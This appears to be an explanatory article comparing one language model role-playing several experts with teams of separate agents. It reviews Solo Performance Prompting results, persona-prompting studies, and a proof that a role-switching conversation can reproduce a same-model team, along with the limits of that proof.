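# One language model playing several collaborators, compared with separate cooperating agents: costs, coordination failures and evaluation

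## What is the difference between one model playing a team and a team of separate agents?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. A user can ask one model to write a discussion among several experts and then give an answer, or a programmer can run several agents, each with its own instructions, that exchange messages. The results can look similar, with named participants, objections and a joint conclusion. The difference is in the text the model receives before it writes each participant's words, and many of the benefits people hope for from a team of AI systems depend on this difference.

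### Basic terms

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function that takes one sequence of tokens and produces another. *Agent-Centric Projection of Prompting Techniques and Implications for Synthetic Training Data* (Dhamani and Maher, 2025) describes how the model produces its output one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until a token comes up that marks the end.

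The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next word. It includes the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and what the model has already written. Every model has a maximum context length, called the context window. Tirmazi and colleagues report a context window of 1,000,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

A prompt is the text someone writes to get the model to do something. A system prompt is a set of instructions that software puts before everything else on each call. A persona is a role or character that the model adopts in response to the prompt. In Solo Performance Prompting, an early method for making one model play a team, a persona can be either an expert, such as a film enthusiast, or a member of the target audience, such as a ten-year-old child (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023, *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy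 in Large Language Models*).

Prompting is zero-shot when the model gets neither extra training for the task nor worked examples of it, but people use the term loosely. Wang and colleagues call their method "pure zero-shot", though their prompt includes two worked examples of a simulated discussion. Those examples come from tasks outside their tests, so the label is accurate only if it means "no examples of the task being tested".

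An agent is a model plus a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out the actions it requests. The model writes a structured request to use a tool, such as a web search or a command that reads a file. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Anthropic's shorthand, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in June 2025, is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a narrower definition, in which an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes over several steps and acts with little or no human oversight, perhaps by delegating to other agents. Research on teams often uses a much broader one. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), an agent is just a base model, a system prompt and a set of tools, and even a component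 that only formats the final output counts.

Models of this kind retain no memory from one call to the next. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how coding assistants reassemble the whole context on every call, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the complete message history. (Providers can store intermediate results in a KV cache, which saves computation but doesn't change the text.) An agent waiting for its turn is therefore more or less a text file, and two agents on the same model are two such files. They are separate because a program keeps their histories apart, and the same program could merge them at any moment.

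### Five ways to check a travel plan

Suppose two travellers have drafted a plan for three days in Lisbon, with a budget of 900 euros excluding flights. Their planned spending is 950 euros: 480 for the hotel, 240 for meals, 110 for tickets and local transport, and 120 for a taxi to a palace outside the city. They have also scheduled a museum visit for a Monday, when the museum is closed, and an eight o'clock dinner on the evening their flight lands at nine. They want a budget expert, a local guide and a critic to review the plan.

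**Plain reasoning** has no participants. The model reads the draft, adds up the costs, goes through the days and writes a corrected plan. Current models often do much of this in thinking tokens before they answer, and may well cover all three angles without naming anyone. Dhamani and Maher ask whether putting "Analyst:" in front of a step in such a reasoning trace would make it a multi-agent system. Under the definitions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), it would not. The paper defines a single-agent system as one with a single "reasoning locus", meaning one sequential loop that one model instance controls. Step-by-step reasoning, tool use and self-reflection all happen inside that loop.

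**One-pass role-play** starts from a prompt that asks for a discussion among the three experts and then a revised plan. The model writes everything in one generation. As the budget expert, it finds the plan 50 euros over. As the guide, it moves the museum to Tuesday and replaces the taxi with a 20-euro train, which brings the total to 850 euros. As the critic, it notices the dinner. Solo Performance Prompting works the same way, except that the model also chooses the experts. All the experts share one context. The model has already written the other two experts' lines when it writes the critic's, and it has the critic's job description in context even when it writes the budget expert's opening lines. The experts also share any search tool.

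In a **role-switching conversation**, the software calls the model three times and keeps one growing history. In the procedure from *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, the software chooses the next role, appends that role's instructions to the history, calls the model, and then appends its answer and any tool results. Unlike in one-pass role-play, the software controls who speaks and when. It can also give the budget expert a calculator and the guide a web search, and prevent the critic from changing a booking. But all the roles share one history, so the critic's turn still includes the pages the guide finds.

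A **same-model team** gives each expert its own context. The budget expert might get only the prices and the spending limit, while the guide gets the itinerary and the critic gets the bare draft. All three can work at once and then send one another their findings. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the company's coding assistant Claude Code, describes a current example. The main agent can start helpers called subagents, each of which can have its own system prompt, tools and permissions. A subagent ordinarily begins with a fresh context, without the main conversation's history or the files the main agent has already read, and works from a short message that the main agent writes for it. By design, most subagents do load the project's standing instruction files, so their contexts overlap somewhat from the start.

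Agents with separate contexts also have to share their findings in messages, which are shorter than the work behind them. If the budget expert reads three hotel pages and reports "950 euros, 50 over", the critic cannot see that one of those pages mentioned a city tax. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which one context keeps the full history available to every step, whereas a team has to compress it into messages.

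What Anthropic calls a fork falls between these two cases. A forked subagent inherits the whole conversation up to the split, then continues in its own context. If the travel conversation were split into three forks, none would be able to see what the others generated after the split.

A **mixed-model team** has the same layout, but at least one expert runs on a different underlying model, so the members differ in training as well as in instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes one such team, built on two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Context windows can differ too. In Claude Code, a subagent's window depends on its own model, so a subagent on a smaller model may be able to read less than the agent that started it.

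| Arrangement | Who sees what | Can turns run at the same time? | Can tools and permissions differ? | Does the underlying model differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | One context, no participants | No | No | No |
| One-pass role-play | All participants share everything written so far | No | No | No |
| Role-switching conversation | Each turn includes all earlier turns | No | Yes, from turn to turn | No |
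| Same-model team | Each agent has its own context plus the messages it receives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixed-model team | Each agent has its own context plus the messages it receives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries describe what each arrangement permits. If a programmer makes the members of a same-model team act strictly in turn, gives them all the same tools and copies every message to everyone, the team differs little from a role-switching conversation.

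### Several personas, or several agents

The terms "multi-persona" and "multi-agent" overlap in use. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chatbot design, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by purpose. A multi-persona system presents several characters to a user, typically on one model, and the characters may share context and memory. A multi-agent system divides a task among agents that work in parallel and may have isolated states, prompts and tools. The distinction is sensible for interface designers, but it leaves out many cases in which nobody reads the discussion and only the final answer matters.

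For those cases, the number of contexts is a more useful test. Dhamani and Maher call a context linear if one sequence holds every message in order, and non-linear if the conversation branches. One-pass role-play and the role-switching conversation are both linear, however many names appear in them. Their personas share one context, whereas each agent in a team has its own. Separate agents don't need personas, so the travellers could start three agents with identical instructions and no persona.

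The test does not settle how to classify every system. Suppose someone gives the Lisbon draft to the same model in five fresh conversations and keeps the most common verdict, a technique known as self-consistency. Dhamani and Maher would class this as non-linear, and so as a kind of multi-agent system. Kim and colleagues call it a single-agent strategy, even though one of their own multi-agent designs has agents work in isolation until something combines their outputs. So a claim that teams beat single agents, or the reverse, may depend partly on whether repeated sampling is counted as a team or a single agent.

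### What teams are supposed to add

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long textbook, gives four reasons for using several agents: they can specialise, they can work in parallel, a second agent can catch the first one's errors, and a group can show abilities that none of its members has. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* gives more practical reasons. Teammates can explore at the same time, own separate pieces of the work and challenge one another's findings. Its example team is close to the Lisbon one, with one member on user experience, one on technical architecture and one as devil's advocate. The benefits promised in these two accounts do not all require the same setup.

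Division of labour is the most familiar reason to use separate agents. Part of it requires only instructions, since any prompt can include "look at the costs and nothing else". The other part is keeping clutter out of the context. An agent with a separate context can read twenty web pages and pass on only three lines to the other agents. This helps if long contexts make models perform worse, as Tirmazi and colleagues report under the name "context rot".

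The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a second agent that can verify, critique or independently re-derive a result. A shared context helps with critique, because the critic has to see the budget expert's sum. It interferes with independent re-derivation, because the model computes the critic's answer from text that already contains the figure of 950.

Teams are also meant to produce more varied ideas. In one-pass role-play, variety comes only from the personas and random sampling. With separate agents, it also comes from what each agent reads, and in a mixed-model team, from differences in the models' training. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* makes the strongest claim, that debate and refinement can lead a group to solutions no single member could reach. A diagram of how the agents communicate does not establish this prediction about performance.

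Separate agents can keep information from each other in a way that one model playing every part can't. Suppose the travellers want to practise haggling with the hotel, and the hotelier must not know that they can pay 900 euros. Two agents with separate contexts can manage this as long as nobody sends the number across. A single model still has the number in its context when it writes the hotelier's lines, so it has to be instructed to write them as if the hotelier didn't know, and it may not follow that instruction well. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) lists private information among the things that prevent a faithful conversion of a team into one agent, along with truly parallel work, opposed objectives and members with different capabilities.

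Finally, separate agents can be faster because they can work at the same time. Three agents that start together finish when the slowest one does, whereas a single context has to produce the three turns in order. Separate agents save this time only when their parts don't depend on each other. A critic that comments on the other two reports has to wait for them in either arrangement.

When one context holds all the collaborators, they can't take turns simultaneously or keep secret from each other anything written in that context. The other benefits, which are focus on a role, useful criticism and a wider range of ideas, might survive at least in part. Dhamani and Maher conjecture that prompts to a single model can "at least partially" replicate the performance gains of multi-agent designs, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

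## How does one prompt make a model play several participants, and how well did it work?

Dhamani and Maher base part of their conjecture on Solo Performance Prompting, the one-pass role-play that Wang et al. introduced in 2023. Later papers use it as a baseline for this kind of prompting. Wang et al. published the whole prompt and the scores of several variants, so readers can work out fairly well which parts helped.

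### The procedure

The prompt begins with a general instruction to name the participants who can contribute to the task and have them discuss it, with criticism and detailed suggestions, until they reach a solution. It then gives two worked examples, which are the same for every task, followed by the task itself.

Suppose the task is to write a story that mentions the last song on Jay Chou's second album, along with facts about the Legend of Zelda games and the Harry Potter films. The model's output goes through five stages.

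1. The model lists the participants. One is always "AI Assistant (you)", who leads the discussion. The model picks the others to suit the task, and here they include a "Jay Chou Fan".
2. The other participants brainstorm. In the fan's turn, the model writes that the song is "An Jing" ("Silence").
3. In the leader's turn, the model writes a first draft of the story.
4. In the other participants' turns, it criticises the draft. As the fan, for example, it checks whether the right song is in the story.
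5. In the leader's turn again, it revises the draft.

The last two stages repeat until the model writes that every participant approves, and it then prints its final answer. No outside program counts votes or checks facts.

Wang and colleagues write ordinary prompting as *y* = *M*(*x*), where *x* is the task, *M* the model and *y* the answer. With words in place of their other symbols, Solo Performance Prompting is

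*y* = *M*(prompt ‖ *x* ‖ participants ‖ brainstorming ‖ drafts and feedback)

where ‖ means that one text follows directly on another. The model computes its final answer from one long text, and it has just written a good part of that text itself. The formula for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for intermediate steps before the answer, has the same form, with the steps in place of the discussion. Formally, then, the method is a chain of thought with speakers' names on the steps, and any benefit has to come from what the discussion format leads the model to write.

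The worked examples show the model what such a discussion looks like. In one, an assistant and a maths expert play the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers (here 6, 12, 1 and 1) to make 24. The expert explains what is wrong with the assistant's first three proposals, and the fourth, 6 × (1 + 1) + 12, is correct. The expert approves it even though the final check contains the incorrect line "12 + 12 = 12". The other example is a poem that explains quantum computers to a ten-year-old. Its participants include a poet, a computer scientist and the child, who doesn't know the word "perplex" and gets a simpler version.

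### What GPT-4 scored

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4. In the trivia task, the model writes a story that must include the answers to five or ten unrelated trivia questions, and the score is the share of the correct answers that appear in the story. In Codenames, the model first gives a one-word hint for some target words and then, in a second role, tries to pick those words out of a longer list. In the logic puzzles, the model reads a description of a row of houses and has to work out who lives where.

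The baselines were a standard prompt, chain of thought, and Self-Refine, which uses separate calls to have the model answer, write feedback on its answer and revise it. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Trivia story, 5 questions | Trivia story, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Chain of thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
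| Self-Refine, one revision | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

Solo Performance Prompting has the best score in every column, but the evidence for its lead is much stronger on the trivia task than on the others. In three runs of the trivia task with five questions, it averaged 80.2 and the standard prompt averaged 74.4, with standard deviations of about one point or less.

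The reason for the trivia gain is less clear. The chain-of-thought prompt for this task asked the model to "make a plan then write", and a plan for a story need not contain the answers to the questions. The brainstorming turns give the model a natural place to write the answers down before it starts the story. The baselines did not include a prompt that said "answer each question, then write the story", which would have been a better test of whether the experts matter. When the task had just one question, all the prompting methods did about equally well. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the discussion helps the model keep track of many separate facts.

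The other two results depend on whether the model was given a generic system prompt, "You are an AI assistant that helps people find information". Each score in the table is the average of one run with this prompt and one without it. On the logic puzzles, chain of thought beat Solo Performance Prompting with the system prompt (69.5 against 66.3) and lost without it (62.1 against 70.4). Solo Performance Prompting's average lead of 2.5 points is equal to five puzzles out of 200. On Codenames, which had only 50 games, Solo Performance Prompting beat the standard prompt by eight points with the system prompt and fell just behind without it (75.5 against 76.3). Because one generic sentence reversed both comparisons, the averages are weak evidence that Solo Performance Prompting has a general advantage.

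### Which parts of the method helped?

Wang and colleagues also ran a version that used only two fixed personas, "AI Assistant" and "Expert". Its average scores were lower on all the tasks: 72.9 and 75.9 on the trivia stories, 38.1 on Codenames and 64.3 on the logic puzzles. They concluded that specific personas, chosen by the model for each task, work better than general ones.

However, much of this gap arose because GPT-4, when given fixed personas, often stopped writing before it reached a final answer, as if another participant were due to reply. Wang and colleagues call this early termination. It happened in 37 of 50 Codenames games with the generic system prompt and in four without it. They did not observe it when GPT-4 chose its own personas. The runs without the system prompt therefore give a cleaner comparison.

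| Task, no system prompt | Standard prompt | Fixed personas | Personas chosen by the model | Early stops with fixed personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia story, 5 questions | 73.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 0 of 100 |
| Trivia story, 10 questions | 76.8 | 81.3 | 84.2 | 1 of 100 |
| Codenames | 76.3 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 4 of 50 |
| Logic puzzles | 58.6 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 15 of 200 |

On the five-question stories, a participant called "Expert" produced almost the whole gain, and specific personas such as "Film Expert" or "Sports Enthusiast" added 0.2 points. On the ten-question stories, specific personas did 2.9 points better, and one run that stopped early can't explain that difference. On the logic puzzles, early termination might explain the whole 5.1-point gap, because the 15 unfinished runs are 7.5% of the total. The format of the discussion seems to have contributed more than the choice of experts.

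Describing the experts in more detail did not help either. When the model wrote a short profile of each participant before the discussion, its average scores were slightly lower on every task (79.1, 83.0, 76.7 and 64.8). The worked examples did make some difference, since scores fell somewhat on all three tasks when Wang and colleagues removed the poem and left only the two-person Game of 24.

### Weaker models

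The same prompt did not produce these gains on GPT-3.5 or Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Early termination was particularly severe with Llama 2. For a Harry Potter story, it listed sensible participants, including a music expert and a medical expert, then wrote "Start collaboration!" and stopped. Adding an instruction to simulate the dialogue did not fix this.

Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as an ability, "cognitive synergy", that emerges only in models at the level of GPT-4, and they compare its emergence to the age at which children begin to play pretend. Three models are weak evidence for that. Llama 2's scores show mainly that it could not follow the format, so they can't show whether the discussion would have helped it. The format is no longer hard to follow. In the 2026 retest described below, a model with 8 billion parameters produced long answers with it and solved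 most of the problems.

A successor to the method shows, though, that following the format isn't enough to improve results. In *Town Hall Debate Prompting*, Sandwar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had one model write three rounds of debate among several personas and then a vote, all in one generation. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting with one worked example on 200 logic grids, each of which the model had to fill in completely. With five personas, the share of puzzles solved rose from 28.9% to 37.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 22.3% to 24% for GPT-4o. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 18.5% to 14% overall and from 78.0% to 54.5% on the easy puzzles. Sandwar and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's debates often went off on tangents or repeated a wrong idea without correcting it.

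In Sandwar and colleagues' most striking result, GPT-4o filled in 49% of individual cells correctly with the debate, up from 36% with chain of thought. It left 22.3% of its answers blank with chain of thought and almost none with the debate. If blank answers scored zero, GPT-4o with chain of thought got roughly 46% of the cells right in the puzzles it answered, so most of the improvement came from answering more of the puzzles. Sandwar and colleagues also ran more than 30 evaluations with between two and 15 personas before choosing the final group sizes, which makes the best size look better than it would on new puzzles.

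### Missing comparisons and later retests

The 2023 experiments leave three gaps. The first is that the multi-persona prompt included two worked examples, while the chain-of-thought prompts gave only an output format. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the examples of careful answers rather than from the personas.

Dhamani and Maher point out that Wang and colleagues also did not compare their method with separate agents. Wang and colleagues mention a version in which a leader assembles a "cabinet" of expert agents, but only as a possible extension. Their results can show that role-play beats a plain prompt, but not that it replaces a team of separate agents.

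Finally, they did not give each method the same number of tokens. They note that Self-Refine needed three times as many calls to the model as their own method. But one call can produce a short answer or several pages of dialogue, so the number of calls is a poor measure of computation.

An independent test from January 2024 fills part of the second gap. Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, ran Solo Performance Prompting on GPT-4 alongside their own method, in which one instance of the model acts as a conductor and calls experts as needed. Each expert is a fresh call to the same model and sees only the instructions the conductor writes for it, so this is a same-model team. Across eight tasks, the standard prompt averaged 54.8%, Solo Performance Prompting 57.7%, chain of thought 59.1% and the conductor with its experts 61.4%. (The last figure is for a version without a tool for running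 code. With the tool, it reached 72.9%.)

Two tasks distort these averages. On the Game of 24, Solo Performance Prompting rose from 3% to 25%, by far its largest gain, but the prompt's first worked example is the same game. If Suzgun and Kalai used the original prompt unchanged, the model had already seen a solved case. On chess problems that ask for checkmate in one move, the method cut the score from 36.4% to 17.2%, while the separate experts raised it to 57.2%. Suzgun and Kalai credit "fresh eyes", meaning that an expert who hasn't read the earlier attempts is less likely to repeat their mistakes. The chess result fits this explanation, but the rest of the data gives it little support. On the other six tasks, Solo Performance Prompting averages 70.0%, the separate experts 70.5% and plain chain of thought 71.5%.

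*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a 2026 paper mainly about whether one conversation can replace a team, includes a retest that does count tokens. It ran the open-weight model Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The method it lists as "MultiPersona", citing Wang and colleagues, solved 84.7% of the problems, compared with 83.5% for chain of thought.

| Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval | Problems solved | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds per problem |
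|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 83.5% | 213 | 74 | 2.6 |
| Chain of thought, five samples | 83.7% | 1,748 | 502 | 17.4 |
| MultiPersona | 84.7% | 1,722 | 846 | 32.4 |

The 1.2-point difference is about two problems, and the model wrote more than eleven times as many tokens to get it. Five samples of chain of thought barely improved on one, so the extra tokens did not help much there either. The model already solves five out of six problems in this set, which may leave little room for any method to improve the score.

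The same paper also has a table of GPT-4o-mini results on six benchmarks, but its MultiPersona row is unreliable. The mean scores are identical to those for chain of thought on five of the six benchmarks, which seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence.

Papers that report results for "Multi-Persona" may mean a different method from Solo Performance Prompting. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of debate methods on GPT-3.5, uses the name for a debate in which one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it and a judge decides. It lists Solo Performance Prompting separately, as one way to prompt a single agent.

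### Does naming an expert add knowledge?

The hope behind all these methods is that a persona will draw more knowledge from the model. Telling a model to speak as a film expert can't add to what it knows about films, because training has already fixed what it can recall without outside sources, but it might make the correct fact more likely to come up. Wang and colleagues admit that they don't know how much it does so. Single-expert prompts helped little in Suzgun and Kalai's test. The standard prompt averaged 54.8%, an expert identity written for each question averaged 54.6%, and a fixed, generic expert averaged 56.9%.

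*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against expert personas. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Accuracy fell in all four subject groups. In one example, the model had to find the probability that two dice add up to at least three. Without a persona, it correctly subtracted the single losing outcome and got 35/36, but as a maths expert it miscounted the losing outcomes as nine.

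Hu and colleagues also tested longer, open-ended answers, which another language model graded out of ten. Personas raised scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science questions and extracting information from a text by up to 0.65 points. Scores for coding fell by 0.65, and those for maths and the humanities fell slightly. Hu and colleagues explain that later training teaches a model to follow instructions about tone and format, and a persona strengthens this behaviour. The model learns facts mostly in earlier training, and a persona may interfere with recalling them. They attribute even the gain in science to a more structured layout that suited the grader, rather than to new facts. The largest benefit they found was in safety, where a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test.

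Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, report a more favourable result. They tested nine open-weight models on more than 21,000 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. General labels such as "expert in history" brought no significant gain overall, but narrow labels fitted to each question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization", brought a small but significant one. Each step towards a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points.

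This gives some support to letting the model choose specific experts for each task. However, a model with 27 billion parameters wrote the narrow labels after reading the questions, and a label like "Minoan civilization" is already a hint about the answer, which may explain part of the benefit. For the smaller models in the test, the hint would come from a stronger model. But larger models gained more from the narrow labels than smaller ones did, and one would expect the opposite if the hints explained all of the gain.

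The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line labels, while Hu and colleagues used generated descriptions of varying length and found that longer ones reduced accuracy more. Both found tasks on which expert personas do worse. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B, in the role of a narrow expert, did significantly worse on 22% of the tasks and better on only half as many. On most tasks, whether the persona's field matched the question made no significant difference. If an expert in the wrong field does about as well as one in the right field, the label can't be giving the model much access to specialist knowledge.

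Irrelevant details about a persona can affect accuracy more than relevant ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models they had a certain name or favourite colour, and accuracy dropped by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Their measure takes the worst result among several names or colours, so it overstates the typical effect, but the average effect was also significantly negative. This is a reason not to give simulated experts names and life stories when the goal is a correct answer.

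All the models in both persona studies are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which usually reason at length before answering. The closest evidence on how personas affect such systems comes from Hu and colleagues, who tested two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona improved these models' answers on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it suited the question. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra prompt text helped by triggering longer reasoning, and that the expertise itself contributed nothing.

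Both studies gave the model one persona at a time, without a discussion. But in one experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, which resembles the draft-and-revise stage of role-play, the model first answered without a persona and then revised its answer with one. Smaller models did worse with this procedure. The largest ones kept the benefit of expert personas and became less sensitive to names and colours, but differences between personas often shrank too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, because the first answer was still in the context and limited how far the persona could depart from it. In one-pass role-play, every participant who speaks after the first draft also has that draft in the context.

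## Can one conversation reproduce what separate agents would do?

Dhamani and Maher base their conjecture on the flexibility of language. A prompt can ask one model to write, as a single dialogue, whatever several agents write in separate conversations. The transcript will have the same form, but not necessarily the same words or answer. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves a stronger result for the role-switching conversation, in which one model takes turns in different roles. Under certain conditions, the model produces exactly what separate agents running on it would produce. The proof is correct, but it covers fewer teams than the paper's summary suggests, and the experiments use a different procedure from the one in the proof.

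### The simulation proposition

In the paper, a team is a workflow, which is a set of agents plus code that decides which agent acts next. At each step, the code picks an agent based on the history so far, then calls the model with that agent's prompt and the history. The model's message and any tool result then become part of the history.

The single-model version, which the paper calls a simulator, keeps one conversation. At each step it sets the system message to the prompt of the agent whose turn it is, supplies the same history, and calls the same model with the same settings. According to the proposition, the two procedures have the same probability distribution over complete transcripts if three conditions hold:

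- Tools are deterministic, so the same input always has the same effect.
- The choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs.
- The model picks its words by a deterministic rule, such as always taking the most probable token, or else both procedures use the same random numbers.

The proof is by induction. Both procedures start from the same task. Suppose they have the same history *h* after some number of steps. They then pick the same agent, with the same prompt *p*, and draw the next message from the same distribution, *b*(· | *p*, *h*), which is the base model *b*'s probabilities for possible messages given *p* and *h*. The same tool call returns the same result, so the histories also agree after the next step, and therefore at the end.

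In the Lisbon example, suppose the budget expert and the guide have finished and the software has sent both reports to the critic. The critic's call and the simulator's third call now contain identical text: the critic's instructions, the draft plan and the two reports. The model receives no other input, so its response doesn't depend on whether the program stores that text under "critic" or "conversation".

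Two of the conditions are stricter than the conclusion needs. If both procedures sample independently from the same probabilities, individual transcripts will differ, but the distribution over transcripts will be the same. Tool results can also be random, as long as they have the same probabilities in both cases. The most important condition, that every agent receives the full history, is missing from the list. It is built into the notation, which has only one history.

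### Teams that the proof leaves out

According to Li, a single agent can faithfully replace a team only if the agents' turns can go in sequence without losing information, their outputs depend only on a shared history, and they all run on the same model. Li classifies pipelines, writer-critic loops and routers that hand work to specialists as meeting these conditions, but not debate.

A router with specialists meets Li's conditions only if the specialists read one another's work. Claude Code's subagents would not qualify, because they ordinarily start with a fresh context. Li rules out debate altogether, but a debate in which every turn is public and the speakers alternate seems to meet all the conditions. The usual kind of debate fails because each participant first answers without having read the others, which isn't possible when they all share one growing history.

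The proof allows for only some kinds of private information. The simulator replaces the system message at every turn, so when the model writes the hotelier's lines, it doesn't see a spending limit that appears only in the traveller's instructions. But anything the traveller's agent works out, such as the price at a rival hotel, goes into the common history, where the hotelier can read it.

The proposition also concerns what the agents write, not how long they take. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports that, with GPT-6 Astra, two agents working in parallel on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were 1.54 times as fast as one. With Claude Opus 5.5, they were 2.02 times as fast. The agents published partial results to a shared context as they worked, and the speed advantage disappeared when they could publish only completed subtasks. So agents can share a good deal of context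 and still finish sooner than one conversation would.

The proof also doesn't cover teams that mix different models, because different models assign different probabilities to the same text, so the induction step fails. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gives a less basic reason, that different models cannot share a KV cache, but a cache affects only cost and speed.

The paper also suggests replacing old turns with summaries when the conversation gets long, and says the proposition still applies. It applies only if the separate agents get the same summaries.

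### One-pass role-play as a special case

A result in *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a framework for generating long dialogues between simulated people, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Luo and Laban compare one-shot generation, in which a model writes a whole dialogue under one prompt, with per-role generation, in which each speaker has its own prompt and sampling settings. Let λ stand for the combination of model, sampling settings and prompt. One-shot generation uses the same λ for every turn, while per-role generation uses λ_A for speaker A's turns and λ_B for speaker B's.

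The proof sets λ_A = λ_B = λ, which turns per-role generation into one-shot generation, so the per-role method can produce every distribution over dialogues that the one-shot method can. Luo and Laban describe the containment as strict, but the proof does not establish this because it gives no example of a distribution that only the per-role method can produce. They also point out that a more expressive method does not necessarily write better dialogues.

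The two results are compatible, because the simulator in the proposition changes the prompt at every turn and so counts as per-role generation under Luo and Laban's definitions. Together, the results imply that a conversation that switches roles this way can do everything that one-pass role-play can, and everything that a same-model team with one shared history can. They don't imply that one-pass role-play can do what the team does, so the proposition doesn't justify replacing a team with a one-pass method such as Solo Performance Prompting.

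### The experiments ran a different procedure

The simulator that the researchers tested appends each role's instructions to the history, as if the user had typed them, instead of replacing the system message. By the critic's turn, the context therefore also contains the instructions for the budget expert and the guide. The simulator appends them because a KV cache ordinarily works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. A new system message would force the model to process the whole history again, so the version covered by the proof would lose most of the saving that the paper claims for a single conversation.

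The separate agents in the experiment also differ from those in the proof. Each is a stateless call that receives only what the workflow's code passes to it, which may not be the full history. With Qwen-3 8B, the same AFlow workflow used 2,302 input tokens per problem in separate calls and 3,269 in one conversation. The paper attributes the increase to accumulated history.

Output length is further evidence that the two arrangements did not produce the same transcripts, because transcripts with the same distribution would have the same average length. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, GPT-4o-mini wrote an average of 871 tokens per question in separate calls and 655 in one conversation. On two of the other five benchmarks, the output was also about a quarter shorter in one conversation.

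Even the labels on the turns can change what a model does. Luo and Laban gave agents the same dialogue history either as a standard transcript or with each agent's own lines marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, human annotators found that an agent slipped into its partner's role in 82% of sampled conversations with the standard transcript and in none with the relabelled one. So it may matter that the tested simulator presents a system prompt as a user's message.

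### How close were the scores?

The researchers used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to design a workflow for each benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini to carry it out in both arrangements. They tested two automatic design methods. AFlow, an existing method, starts from a simple workflow, repeatedly modifies its code and builds on the versions that score well on practice questions. OneFlow, the paper's own method, adds a second designer that tries to make each proposal cheaper, which leads to fewer agents with longer prompts. Both searches ran for up to 20 rounds.

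The table shows averages over three runs. HumanEval and MBPP contain programming problems, GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and DROP contains reading questions. Scores for HotpotQA and DROP measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark (test questions) | Plain prompt | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
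|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (131) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (341) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (1,055) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (486) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (800) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (800) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* concludes that a single agent can match a team of agents. This is fair for OneFlow, where the two arrangements are never more than 0.7 points apart. But OneFlow's workflows are short, so a shared history has fewer steps to affect. On HotpotQA, the two arrangements have identical scores, token counts and costs, which suggests that OneFlow had settled on a single call to the model and there was no team to simulate.

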